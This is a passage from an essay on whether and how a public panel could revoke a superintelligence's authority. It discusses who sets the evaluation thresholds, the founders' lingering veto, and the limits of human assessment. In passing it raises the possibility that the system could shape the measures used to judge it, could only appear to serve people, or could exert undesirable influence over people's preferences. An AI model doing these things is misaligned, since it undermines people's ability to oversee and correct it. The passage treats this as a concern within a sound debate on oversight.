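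Another worry is that whoever judges the test holds the power, because somebody has to choose the organisers, set the threshold at 55 per cent instead of 60, and decide whether a muddled result counts as a refusal. Landemore and Tang similarly argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival if AI companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. By the same reasoning, the superintelligence should have no part in setting or applying the thresholds. A society can limit everyone else's discretion by writing the rules before it grants the authority, when people don't yet know which side the rules will favour, and by publishing the anonymous data so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

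This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Because the founders write the rules at the start, they regain a mild veto over later decisions, and a later majority would need some way to change those rules. A neutral formula can't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would have to do nothing in many situations.

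The last objection is that panel members may be unable to assess a system far more capable than they are. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that people couldn't follow even with full access to it. A diligent reader can follow a 200-page court judgment because the judge thinks in the same way as the reader, but a superintelligence may think differently. People might instead judge the system by its results, as they do with a central bank. But it could be very hard to tell what would have happened without the system, and the system might be able to shape the measures people used to judge it.

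The panel is assessing the public's change of mind, not the system, but that is only part of the answer. An opinion is considered only if the person has met the relevant facts, and two of the most relevant are whether the authority has prevented disasters and what would happen if it ended. A better answer is that people who want to keep the authority know no more about these things than people who want to end it. A member may conclude that nobody can tell whether the system is serving people or only appears to be, and that nothing should hold power over a society on those terms. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, on whom Rost draws, holds that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if it is never used. A person can understand that argument without technical knowledge, hear the best case against it and still accept it a year later, so it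 would be a considered reason for revocation even if the system had never made a mistake.
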